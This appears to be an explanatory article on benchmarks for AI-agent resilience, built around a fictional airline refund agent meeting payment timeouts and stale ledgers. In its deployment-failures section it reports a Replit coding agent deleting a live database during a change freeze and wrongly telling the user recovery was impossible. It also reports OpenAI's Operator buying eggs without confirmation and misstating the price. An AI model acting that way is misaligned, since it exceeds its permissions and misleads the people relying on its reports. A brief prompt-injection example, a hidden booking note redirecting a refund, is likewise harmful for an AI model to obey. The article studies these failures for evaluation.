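# Benchmark tasks for measuring the resilience of AI systems in real-world conditions

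## What resilience means and how a benchmark task tests it

Resilience is a system's ability to withstand a disturbance, recover from it and adapt to it. The idea comes from engineering, and AI researchers have adopted it as language models have begun to work as agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as querying a database or requesting a payment. Tools break, records go out of date and customers change their minds, so an agent that does well when everything works may still cause harm in ordinary use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. A resilience benchmark contains tasks in which something goes wrong, and its scores measure how each system responds.

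### One refund request as a benchmark task

Suppose that an airline lets an agent handle refunds. The agent can read bookings, cancel them and send money back through the airline's payment service. This fictional case is close to the airline domain of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations. In that domain, an agent books, modifies and cancels flights and provides refunds. The benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), includes a written policy for the airline agent. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the agent's tools in that version, including functions for looking up a reservation, cancelling it and transferring the customer to a human. The fictional agent also has a tool that pays out money.

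A customer asks the agent to cancel a trip and refund the $240 fare. A designer turns this request into a benchmark task by supplying an instruction, a starting environment and a rule for judging the result. The instruction combines the customer's request with the airline's refund policy. The environment is a simulated copy of the airline's systems, in which the booking exists, the fare is refundable, and the payment ledger shows the $240 charge and no refund.

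The agent looks up the booking and checks the fare rules. It lists the cancellation details and waits for the customer to agree, because the policy in τ²-Bench requires explicit confirmation before any change to the booking database. It cancels the booking, calls the payment service with the amount and the customer's card, receives a confirmation and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The final state of the environment is a cancelled booking and a ledger with exactly one $240 refund.

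A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the attempt passed. The airline tasks of τ²-Bench use a program, which *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes briefly and reuses along with the tasks. The program replays a reference list of correct actions on a fresh copy of the database and checks that the result exactly matches the database the agent left. The agent must also have told the customer every fact the task requires. The score is the product of these two conditions, so failing either one gives zero. In AppSci-Bench a language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its judgment does not affect the score, so an agent that cancelled the booking without waiting for the customer to say yes could still pass.

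A run is one attempt by one system at one task. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls it a trial in its engineering guidance, and uses "transcript" for the complete record of outputs, tool calls and intermediate results. Outputs vary between runs, so researchers repeat each task. They may report pass@1, the share of runs that pass; pass@k, the share of tasks the system passes at least once in k runs; or pass^k, the share of tasks it passes in all k runs.

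A benchmark task tests a model together with its harness, the software through which the model reads files, calls tools and acts. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gives command-line agents and frameworks as examples of harnesses. It notes that a harness could affect results because it may resend a failed call without notifying the model, or change the information the model receives. A score therefore applies to the model and harness in combination.

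### When the payment times out

Everything so far happened in the clean condition, which is the task as designed, without any disturbance. A disturbance is any departure from the clean condition, such as a fault, a changed interface, stale data or a new event. A fault occurs when a component fails or returns something wrong. Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault during a run to see how the system responds.

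The task then injects a fault into the refund. The agent calls the payment service, which sends the $240 and records it in the ledger, but the agent receives a timeout message instead of a reply.

That message can appear in several situations. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a protocol for testing what agents do after a timeout, distinguishes a call that failed before it took effect, a call that is still running, and a call that finished but whose result the agent cannot see yet. Retrying completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two. One remedy, used in payment systems, is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. A service that supports these keys executes each labelled request at most once and answers a repeat with the original result. The table lists the agent's options against what may have happened to the call.

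| What really happened | Send a new payment | Check the ledger, then send if it shows no refund | Resend with the original key | Report success without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment never went out | One refund | One refund | One refund | No refund |
| The payment went out and the reply was lost | Two refunds | One refund, if the ledger is up to date | One refund | One refund |
| The payment is still in progress | Two refunds | Two refunds, if the check comes too early | One refund | One refund |

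Checking the ledger works in the refund case because the money has already left and the ledger shows it. Li proves that checking cannot work in general. Suppose that in one case the payment never goes out, and in another it goes out very late. The ledger looks the same in both cases until the late payment lands. An agent that always completes the refund when the payment never went out must at some point resend it, so it will also resend a payment that is merely late, and the refund will be paid twice. If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can wait that long and then check. If it attached a key to the original request, it doesn't need to wait.

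The harm from a second call depends on the service. In Li's simulated billing service, a refund is naturally idempotent, so repeating it changes nothing. The fictional airline's service lacks that protection, so a second call pays the customer another $240.

### Four stages of a resilient response

A good response to the timeout has four stages: notice the problem, limit the damage, recover or hand over, and adapt. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and a founder of resilience engineering, draws a similar list of skills from organisations that run critical digital infrastructure (Woods 2016, *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*). The skills include recognising anomalies, blocking potential cascades, deciding which functions to preserve, preparing to recover and, afterwards, reviewing the incident without blame.

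Noticing a disturbance takes more than reading the error message. When a refund request times out, nobody yet knows whether the customer has the money, and a test can count the agent as having noticed this if its next actions fit that uncertainty. An agent that treats the timeout as proof of failure may pay the customer twice. Other disturbances produce no error at all, as when a ledger lags by two minutes and doesn't yet show the refund. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports treating noticing as a separate stage, because it defines the recovery of accurate beliefs about the environment separately from the recovery of correct actions, and an agent can regain accurate beliefs and still act badly.

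Limiting the damage means preventing the fault from spreading while its cause is still unclear. The refund agent should hold back any second payment and not tell the customer that the refund is complete. The broader engineering term is graceful degradation, which means losing performance gradually, or stopping safely, instead of failing abruptly. The agent has to act early because some harm is permanent. Li counts a duplicate payment even if the agent later reverses it, because the customer's account received the extra transaction.

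To recover, the agent reads the ledger, finds the $240 and confirms the refund. If the ledger is unavailable and the payment had no key, the best remaining action may be to hand over to a person. The τ²-Bench policy allows a transfer only when the request falls outside what the agent can do, so a task designer has to decide whether an unresolvable timeout meets that condition. When handing over, the agent should mention that a payment may already have gone out, or the human colleague may send a duplicate. Recovery time and cost are separate measurements.

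Adapting means changing later behaviour in response to the disturbance. Within the same run, the agent might attach a key to its next payment. It can adapt across runs only if it keeps some memory or its developers change the model or the harness, so a benchmark that resets everything between runs will miss that kind of adaptation. Resilience also depends on what the agent does before the disturbance, since a key protects a payment only if the agent attached it to the first attempt. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required.

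### The engineering origin of the term

The English word goes back to the Latin *resilire*, to rebound or recoil, and the Torrens Resilience Institute (2010) traces its technical use to materials science in the early nineteenth century. By the 2010s engineers were using it for several different properties. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, sorted these uses into four senses:

- Rebound is the return to normal after a shock. The refund agent rebounds if, after the timeout, it ends with one refund and a correctly informed customer.
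- Robustness, which some authors treat as a synonym of resilience, is the capacity to absorb disturbances. The agent is robust if it still reads bookings correctly after the airline renames a field in its database.
- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its normal limits. If an airport closes and the airline issues a refund rule that the agent's instructions do not cover, an agent with this ability settles the cases that it can and passes on the rest.
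- Sustained adaptability is the ability of a whole network to go on adapting as conditions change. Here the unit is the airline, with its staff, software and suppliers, over years.

The senses of resilience can conflict. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite electricity poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but harder and more expensive to restore. Similarly, if an airline blocked all repeat payments, it would prevent duplicates but also stop the agent from completing a refund that never went out.

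Woods reserves "resilience" for the response to surprise. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) describes it as a set of capacities that exist before the event that requires them. The paper also cites work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle on systems that withstand the disturbances their designers planned for but remain "fragile to unexpected perturbations and design flaws". This definition raises a difficulty for any benchmark, because its designer chooses each fault in advance. Arguably, a fault only has to surprise the agent and its developers, which it can do as long as they have not seen it. That argument weakens once a benchmark is public and developers can train on its faults. A good score is then evidence of robustness and rebound under the prepared faults, but weaker evidence of graceful extensibility. It also does not establish the benchmark's predictive validity, the degree to which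 its scores forecast behaviour in deployment.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine alone can be resilient. Woods calls catching surprises a fundamentally human capability, however much technology assists it. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) defines resilience for groups of humans, machines or both as the ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist and recover from events that threaten their joint welfare, and to transform in response to them. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) applies Woods's scheme to simulated household robots but leaves out sustained adaptability because it is harder to observe during execution. The refund agent's test has the same limit, because a run of a few minutes can show a rebound but not years of adaptation.

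### Robustness, reliability and resilience in AI agents

The survey *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines resilience as the "ability of systems to withstand, adapt to, and recover from disruptive events", a definition it takes from Chacon-Chamorro's research group. It defines robustness as success under altered conditions, and reliability as consistent performance over time and across repetitions.

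*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses reliability as the umbrella term for consistency across runs, robustness, predictability (whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (defined as limits on the harm a failure causes). It also describes robustness to faults as "resilience to infrastructure failures". Because researchers use these terms differently, a reader comparing two benchmarks has to check what each one measures.

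Narrower definitions distinguish resilience from robustness and reliability. Robustness is how little performance falls under a disturbance. Reliability is dependable behaviour across repeated runs and ordinary variation, including limited harm when a run fails. Resilience is the ability to withstand a disturbance, recover from it and adapt. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) makes the same contrast in engineering terms, defining robustness as resistance to change without reorganisation.

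Suppose one version of the refund agent passes as often after any small change as it does in the clean condition, whether the airline renames a field, dates arrive in a new format, or a customer writes "scrap my trip" instead of "cancel my booking". After a timeout, however, it always sends a new payment without reading the ledger. This version is robust to small changes and behaves consistently, but it never recovers from the lost reply. Another version fails some easy tasks because of unfamiliar date formats, yet after a timeout it finds the original payment and confirms it. It is less robust to small changes but more resilient to the fault. If it recovers in only six runs out of ten, it can recover, but not reliably.

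An agent that was never affected by a fault and an agent that made a mistake and repaired it may leave the same final state and receive the same score. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* describes two robots that receive the same household instruction and reach the same outcome, but one does so only after repeated backtracking, replanning and unsafe behaviour. A grader therefore needs the transcript as well as the final state to see whether an agent recovered from a mistake.

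### Accidents and attacks

The timeout was an accident. Suppose instead that someone hides text in a booking note telling the agent to send the refund to a different card. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places hostile instructions in material the agent reads. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their account of reliability, which covers only natural variation and incidental faults. Lassiter and Bent list adversarial robustness separately from robustness to faults, environmental changes and rephrased instructions.

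Separating accidental faults from attacks helps because a designer can estimate how often faults happen and weight them accordingly. A lost reply, for example, does not become more common because an agent handles it badly. An attacker, however, looks for the weakest point and tries again when a defence changes, so past frequency is a poor guide. Faults and attacks sometimes look the same to the agent. The payment service may time out because a cable broke or because someone flooded it with traffic, and in both cases the agent should avoid paying twice. But handling broken cables well is not evidence that the agent would ignore the note in the booking.

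## Why existing benchmarks miss real-world disturbances

Many benchmarks test AI agents only in clean conditions, without disturbances. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes the underlying assumption as a "clean interface", in which the rules of the environment stay the same, tools and sensors work, and one explicit goal defines success. Leaving out disturbances makes a benchmark easier to build and grade, but it also lets an agent score well without ever having to notice a problem. Computer-vision researchers faced the same difficulty with image classifiers, and much of the evidence on whether adding artificial disturbances solves it comes from their experiments.

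### Fixed environments and working tools

In a typical agent benchmark, every run starts from the same saved copy of the environment, tool calls return correct replies, and records change only when the agent or the simulated customer changes them. All systems therefore face the same conditions, but none needs to check whether a reply is correct. If no payment times out, a refund agent that sends a new payment after every timeout will get the same score as one that checks the ledger first.

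Running each task only once also hides whether an agent fails consistently on particular tasks or at random. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a mean success rate cannot distinguish these two kinds of agent when they fail equally often. For example, two versions of the refund agent might each pass 80% of their tasks. If one always fails on bookings with several passengers, the airline can send those bookings to its staff. If the other fails one run in five on every kind of booking, the airline cannot tell which refunds to check.

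### Tasks that are easy to grade

A program can easily grade a run when only one final state is correct. After a disturbance, several may be. If a payment times out and the ledger is unavailable, the agent might reasonably wait for the ledger to return or hand the case to a person. A grader that compares the database with a single reference copy will mark at least one of these responses wrong, so a designer who wants automatic grading has a reason to drop the task.

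*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark designers make such choices. It is a systematic review of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability that a benchmark claims to measure. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search and screening by a language model reduced these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

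Exact matching against a stored answer was the most common scoring method. It was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks contained complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% consisted entirely of constructed tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all test items came from readily accessible datasets.

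Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators, to illustrate the problem with choosing test questions for convenience. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a score does not predict how a model handles larger numbers. A test built from refund requests has the same weakness if its designer picks them because each has one clear outcome.

Some evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of the papers, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers had an average agreement of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample ends in 2024, so it does not cover agent benchmarks from the following two years.

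Researchers can also check validity statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores from benchmarks of the same ability should agree with each other, and that the pattern of agreement should separate that ability from others. Two resilience benchmarks should therefore rank systems in roughly the same order, and that order should differ from the ranking on clean tasks. If it matches the clean-task ranking, the resilience scores may only be measuring general ability.

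### Averages that hide rare, costly failures

An average counts all failures equally. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a harmless formatting error with the deletion of files. In the refund case, two agents might each pass 97 of 100 tasks. The first leaves three refunds unfinished, so three customers have to write again. The second pays three customers twice, which costs the airline $720.

Rare events may also be missing from the test. Suppose one refund payment in 500 times out. A benchmark of 100 refund requests drawn at random from ordinary traffic has an 82% chance of containing no timeouts, yet an airline that handles 10,000 refunds a day would see about 20 daily. A larger sample helps only up to a point. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and no practical number of benchmark runs could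 confirm a rate that low. Fault injection avoids part of the problem because researchers can trigger a rare event and study the system's response without waiting for the event to occur.

The response still needs its own score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability figure because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look good. Most benchmark papers give readers little help in judging the averages, since only 16.0% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

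### Image corruptions and natural changes

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave vision researchers a standard set of disturbances. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, consists of test photographs from ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, that have been damaged by algorithm. It has 15 types of corruption drawn from noise, blur, weather and digital effects, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test.

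Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier on one corruption by adding up its error rates at the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older baseline network. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, on which AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. But it made fewer mistakes on clean images too, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much performance fell from clean to corrupted images, they found negligible improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet networks.

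Averaging results into a single score loses information about severity. In an experiment from *CNS-Bench* (2025), a robustness benchmark for image classifiers, the ranking of the models could change across seven levels of the ImageNet-C contrast corruption, and a global average did not show these changes.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether robustness to artificial damage carries over to changes that nobody designed. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, they tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. The natural tests used unmodified images and included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that reproduces the original test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

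A more accurate classifier tends to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues needed a way to separate robustness from accuracy. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% after a change and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second still has the higher score, but it has lost far more. Their measure, effective robustness, is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy after the change. The term β(acc₁) is the accuracy after the change that an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would reach. A model with ρ above zero does better than its general accuracy predicts.

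Taori and colleagues then compared robustness to artificial changes with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Most techniques designed to improve robustness gave little or no benefit on the natural tests. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it helped only slightly, at best reducing the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

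Other researchers soon disputed the contrast between artificial and natural changes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) reports that every tested technique that improved scores on ImageNet-C also improved them on naturally blurry photographs. The paper concludes that ImageNet-C is a "controlled and systematic proxy" for real-world robustness.

More recent evidence varies by the type of corruption. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for models that label every pixel of a road scene. Average performance under artificial corruptions correlated at 0.759 with performance on photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The correlation was 0.867 for snow alone, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes.

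These findings conflict less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw performance, so a model that was better at everything would have raised the correlation, whereas Taori and colleagues subtracted that effect. The natural tests also differed. ImageNetV2 is a new set of ordinary photographs, so it tests whether resistance to fog and blur transfers to an unrelated kind of change, while the blurry photographs test whether artificial blur predicts real blur. Image experiments cannot establish whether agents behave in a similar way, but if they do, a simulated timeout could be a fair test of how an agent handles real timeouts and still reveal little about how it copes with a new refund rule.

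### Public tests and training data

Even if no answers leak, developers can raise a score by training on a public benchmark's disturbances or by choosing the model version that does best on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich foresaw this and discouraged researchers from training on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

That rule became hard to keep when developers started training on images collected from the whole web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web-collected dataset LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar damage. Modern models had therefore already trained on the kinds of disturbance that ImageNet-C tests. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) supports this explanation. It rules out several alternatives, including the size of the training set, and concludes that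 the choice of training data accounts for most of the robustness of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

Li and colleagues built a replacement with six distortions that web images rarely contain, such as photographs rebuilt as mosaics of smaller pictures or covered with stickers. The new test distinguished more clearly between nine models trained on web data. Their scores had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common robustness tests.

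The new distortions are deliberately artificial because models trained on web-scale data had probably already seen all the realistic ones. Designers of agent benchmarks could face a similar choice between novel and realistic faults, since a fault strange enough to be missing from the training data may never occur in a real payment service.

Tests built around current models' mistakes can go out of date even faster. Taori and colleagues describe Swag, a test of common-sense inference whose designers filtered out questions that existing language models could easily answer. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. A set of faults chosen because today's agents fail on them could become outdated just as quickly.

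### Disturbances that arrive together

ImageNet-C applies its corruptions one at a time, apart from light compression when the images are saved, because there are too many combinations to test. Its fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, make 75 versions. Testing them in pairs would take 2,625 versions, since there are 105 pairs and 25 severity combinations for each.

Tests that introduce one disturbance at a time can miss failures that require two. Suppose the refund agent checks the ledger after every timeout and sends a new payment if it finds no refund. If only the payment service's reply goes missing, the agent finds the $240 refund in the ledger and stops. If only the ledger lags, the agent receives confirmation from the payment service and doesn't check the ledger. It passes both tests. But if the reply goes missing while the ledger is lagging, the agent finds no refund and pays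 again, so the customer receives $480.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built a test in which disturbances overlap. Five language models played a grid game in which each had to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. They could see only nearby squares, some of which the game showed incorrectly, and some of their moves failed. The conditions changed every 25 steps, the game moved the player elsewhere every 50 steps, and the player's abilities changed every 100 steps.

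With everything switched on, no model won more than half of its games on any grid size. GPT-5.2's win rate fell from 48% on the smallest grid to 26% on the largest. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the smallest and largest grids and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle one, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka take as a sign that rankings are unstable. But each figure is based on 50 games, and the leads on the smallest and middle grids were a single game, so the changes in ranking could be due to chance.

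Adding disturbances does not always make a test harder. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares single and combined changes to image data. A spurious correlation, in which an irrelevant feature happens to predict the right answer during training, hurt models more than other changes did, alone or combined. A designer therefore has to look for combinations that interact, as the lost reply and the slow ledger do.

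### Three failures in deployment

Rabanser and colleagues cite three cases in which, they write, an agent failed in use after developers had judged it capable in internal assessments.

The first happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a software-development platform. Fortune (2025), citing his posts, reports that during a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually. The agent also said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent had just been wrong about the recovery.

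Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones to "prevent this categorically", according to a post that NDTV reproduced. This protection is outside the model, so a benchmark would capture it only if it tested the model inside Replit's own setup.

The second case involved Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, whose account the NZ Herald republished, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart, where Fowler had a saved credit card, and bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, although Operator reported $19.68. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should have asked for confirmation first. Keegan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here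 to slowly take over your computer* that Operator made a consequential mistake 13% of the time in early trials, so testing had already given some warning. In this case, a stricter rule about when to release the agent might have made more difference than a better benchmark.

New York City's chatbot for business owners is the third case. The city had promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). Reporters found that it told employers they could take workers' tips and shops they could refuse cash, both illegal in the city. When Entrepreneur magazine tried it, the bot gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour instead of $16 and made mistakes about rules that had changed that year. The city left it online at the time, but City & State (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since removed it.

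The table sets out what a benchmark would have needed in order to reveal each failure.

| Failure | What the task needed to contain | What the grader needed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Replit deletes a live database | A live database within reach, an order to change nothing, queries that return no results, and a working way to restore data | Whether the live data survived, and whether the agent's statements about recovery were true |
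| Operator buys eggs | A request for information only, a saved credit card, and a minimum order that rules out the cheapest offer | Whether the agent bought anything without confirmation, whatever price it reported |
| New York's chatbot gives illegal advice | Questions from business owners, including some about rules that had just changed | Whether each answer matched current law, as verified by a lawyer |

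The out-of-date wage is a clear case of stale data, but some of the other errors did not depend on a disturbance. The city has required shops to accept cash since 2020, so an ordinary accuracy test with verified answers could have caught the cash error. The table also relies on hindsight. Before the purchase, a test designer would have had to think of combining a saved card with a request only about prices.

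### The case for controlled benchmarks

Real failures are a poor basis for comparing systems, because nobody can repeat them under the same conditions. Fowler could reconstruct only part of what Operator did and never learned why it bought the eggs. Lemkin's single experience with Replit cannot establish whether empty query results made deletion more likely, but a controlled test could, by running the same task many times with them and many times without them. New York's chatbot changed while people were examining it, and by the time Entrepreneur repeated some of The Markup's questions, the bot was answering several correctly.

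Natural data are also hard to collect and interpret. Agnihotri and colleagues note that collecting varied photographs takes considerable resources, whereas an algorithm can add fog to any existing picture. The 2023 survey *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* adds that real images can differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to determine what kind of change a test contains. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed their corruptions in advance partly to stop researchers from changing the criteria or reporting only the results that suited them.

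Taori and colleagues call artificial changes a good starting point because researchers can define them precisely and apply them to any image. They also ask for tests that use natural changes.

All these advantages come from control over the environment, and designers keep that control when they add a disturbance. Every refund agent can face the same lost reply and the same slow ledger, as often as necessary. Designers still have to check whether each simulated fault resembles the real one, since artificial snow turned out to be a good substitute for real snow, but artificial fog was a poor substitute for real fog.

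## Choosing the disturbances and how much each should count

No benchmark can include every disturbance, so a designer must choose which ones to test and how much each should add to the score. Both choices depend on the claim the benchmark must support. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers billing questions. The operator accepts one version of the agent for billing disputes only if testing shows, with 95% confidence, that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The threshold is hypothetical, but the claim specifies the system, the users, the conditions and the losses that matter.

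A claim for the refund agent might be that this version, in its current harness and with the airline's present booking and payment systems, pays customers the wrong total in fewer than one in 1,000 requests. Each part of the claim affects the choice of disturbances. If customers write in four languages, the benchmark needs requests in all four. If only a wrong payment counts as a loss, an agent that stops safely when the ledger is down has not failed, but the same run would be a failure if the claim were about finished refunds.

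Zhao also distinguishes testing to find faults, which should use hard and suspicious cases, from testing to decide whether a system is reliable enough to accept, which needs cases that reflect actual use. A long list of faults can be a poor guide to reliability. In a study of nine large IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, but removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

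Software engineers call the pattern of actual use an operational profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) defines it as the probability of each type of request, where requests of the same type are about equally difficult. The refund agent's profile might include the share of requests that arrive while the payment service is slow.

### Logs, incident reports, hazard analysis and expert judgement

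Usage logs can show how often something happens, but someone has to interpret the entries. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, examined three months of logs from six developers who used coding agents. The harness stopped 81 of 52,953 shell calls (commands to the operating system), or about one in 650, because they reached a time limit. But two annotators agreed that 27 of the 81 were loops the agent had written to wait for unfinished work, such as a software build. A designer who treated every logged timeout as a broken tool would count at least 27 faults too many.

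Other faults look like normal calls in a log. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately altered requests to commercial data services. One people-search service expected a company-size range written with a comma. When the request used a hyphen, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no range. It also sent the standard success code. The research team includes staff of Monid, whose platform carried the requests. The team criticises earlier robustness tests for injecting a "distribution" of faults that nobody had measured, and notes that one published list of tool faults omits ignored filters.

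Incident reports cover failures that caused visible harm, including some that a single company's logs would never contain, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often failures happen. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. News-based databases also favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The paper's case study of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it found two matching database entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. It estimated the number of harmful conversations behind those entries at two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Turning such counts into weights would require knowing how many conversations took place.

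Less dramatic failures rarely reach these databases. A customer who receives two refunds may not complain, and a journalist is unlikely to write about the mistake. Companies hold better records of their own systems, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, but outsiders usually cannot see them. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends that researchers work with these companies and use logs of near misses, which are failures that someone caught before they took effect. For the airline, a near miss would be a duplicate payment that a clerk cancelled in time.

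Hazard analysis starts from possible losses and works back to their causes, so it can identify a disturbance before it happens. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers use in aviation. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects, asks what each person values, and turns each value into a possible loss. The analyst then finds behaviour that could cause the loss and writes a requirement that rules it out. In the paper's example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though no tool has broken and nobody has attacked the agent.

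The airline wants the refund agent to pay each refund once, so one loss is a duplicate payment. The agent could cause this loss by sending a second payment after a timeout. The designer then asks when the agent might do that and identifies two disturbances, the lost reply and the slow ledger.

This procedure does not estimate how often disturbances occur, and its results depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same method to AI tools that help engineers with safety analysis, which analysts normally leave outside the boundary. It finds hazards that the usual analysis misses, such as an unlogged model call. Wide-ranging agents are also difficult to analyse, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with one narrow job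 for this reason.

Expert judgement can fill gaps in the other sources, such as when a payment service is too new to have a history, but the answer depends on who is on the panel. Mengesha and colleagues rank expert estimates below both direct measurements and estimates assembled from several partial sources. They recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. For example, if the airline's engineers put the share of stale booking records anywhere between one in 100 and one in 50,000, the designer should still test stale records but should not claim to know their weight.

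Hazard analysis is therefore the better source for the list of disturbances, and logs for their weights. Incident reports and experts can add disturbances to the list, and experts can sometimes narrow the range for a weight.

### Building tasks from logged requests

Two recent benchmarks start from logs of what people asked agents to do. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used 10,456,576 anonymised requests to personal AI assistants, from users who had agreed to share them for research. One model converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm grouped similar requests into clusters. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters and judged whether the requests in each cluster belonged together. It kept 233 clusters and wrote a short scenario for each.

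To turn a scenario into a task, a developer first built a realistic workspace with files and simulated applications. The workspace had to pass an automated check and review by two human annotators. The developer then wrote the full task. An automated review used trial runs by two models to assess the task's difficulty and fairness, and two senior reviewers each had to accept it. Koc and colleagues permanently dropped any task that failed more than three reviews. The process produced 100 tasks, which the benchmark grades for correctness and safety.

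In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a dinner party. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email confirms that a private party has booked it for that evening. This is a good test of handling stale data, but only the request comes from the logs. The developer added the outdated listing while creating a realistic workspace, so the number of such conflicts in ShellBench does not show how often users meet them. Taking the largest clusters also leaves out rare requests, and with 100 tasks for 233 scenarios, many common kinds of request have no task either. Outsiders cannot compare the tasks with the original requests because the dataset is private.

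Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to individual sessions in *REALCLAWBENCH*. They drew on 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used tools through OpenClaw, a popular harness. For each selected session, they rebuilt the files and software the agent had started with, rewrote the request so it made sense on its own, and wrote a program to check the result. Cleaning, quality checks and review reduced the sessions to 281 tasks.

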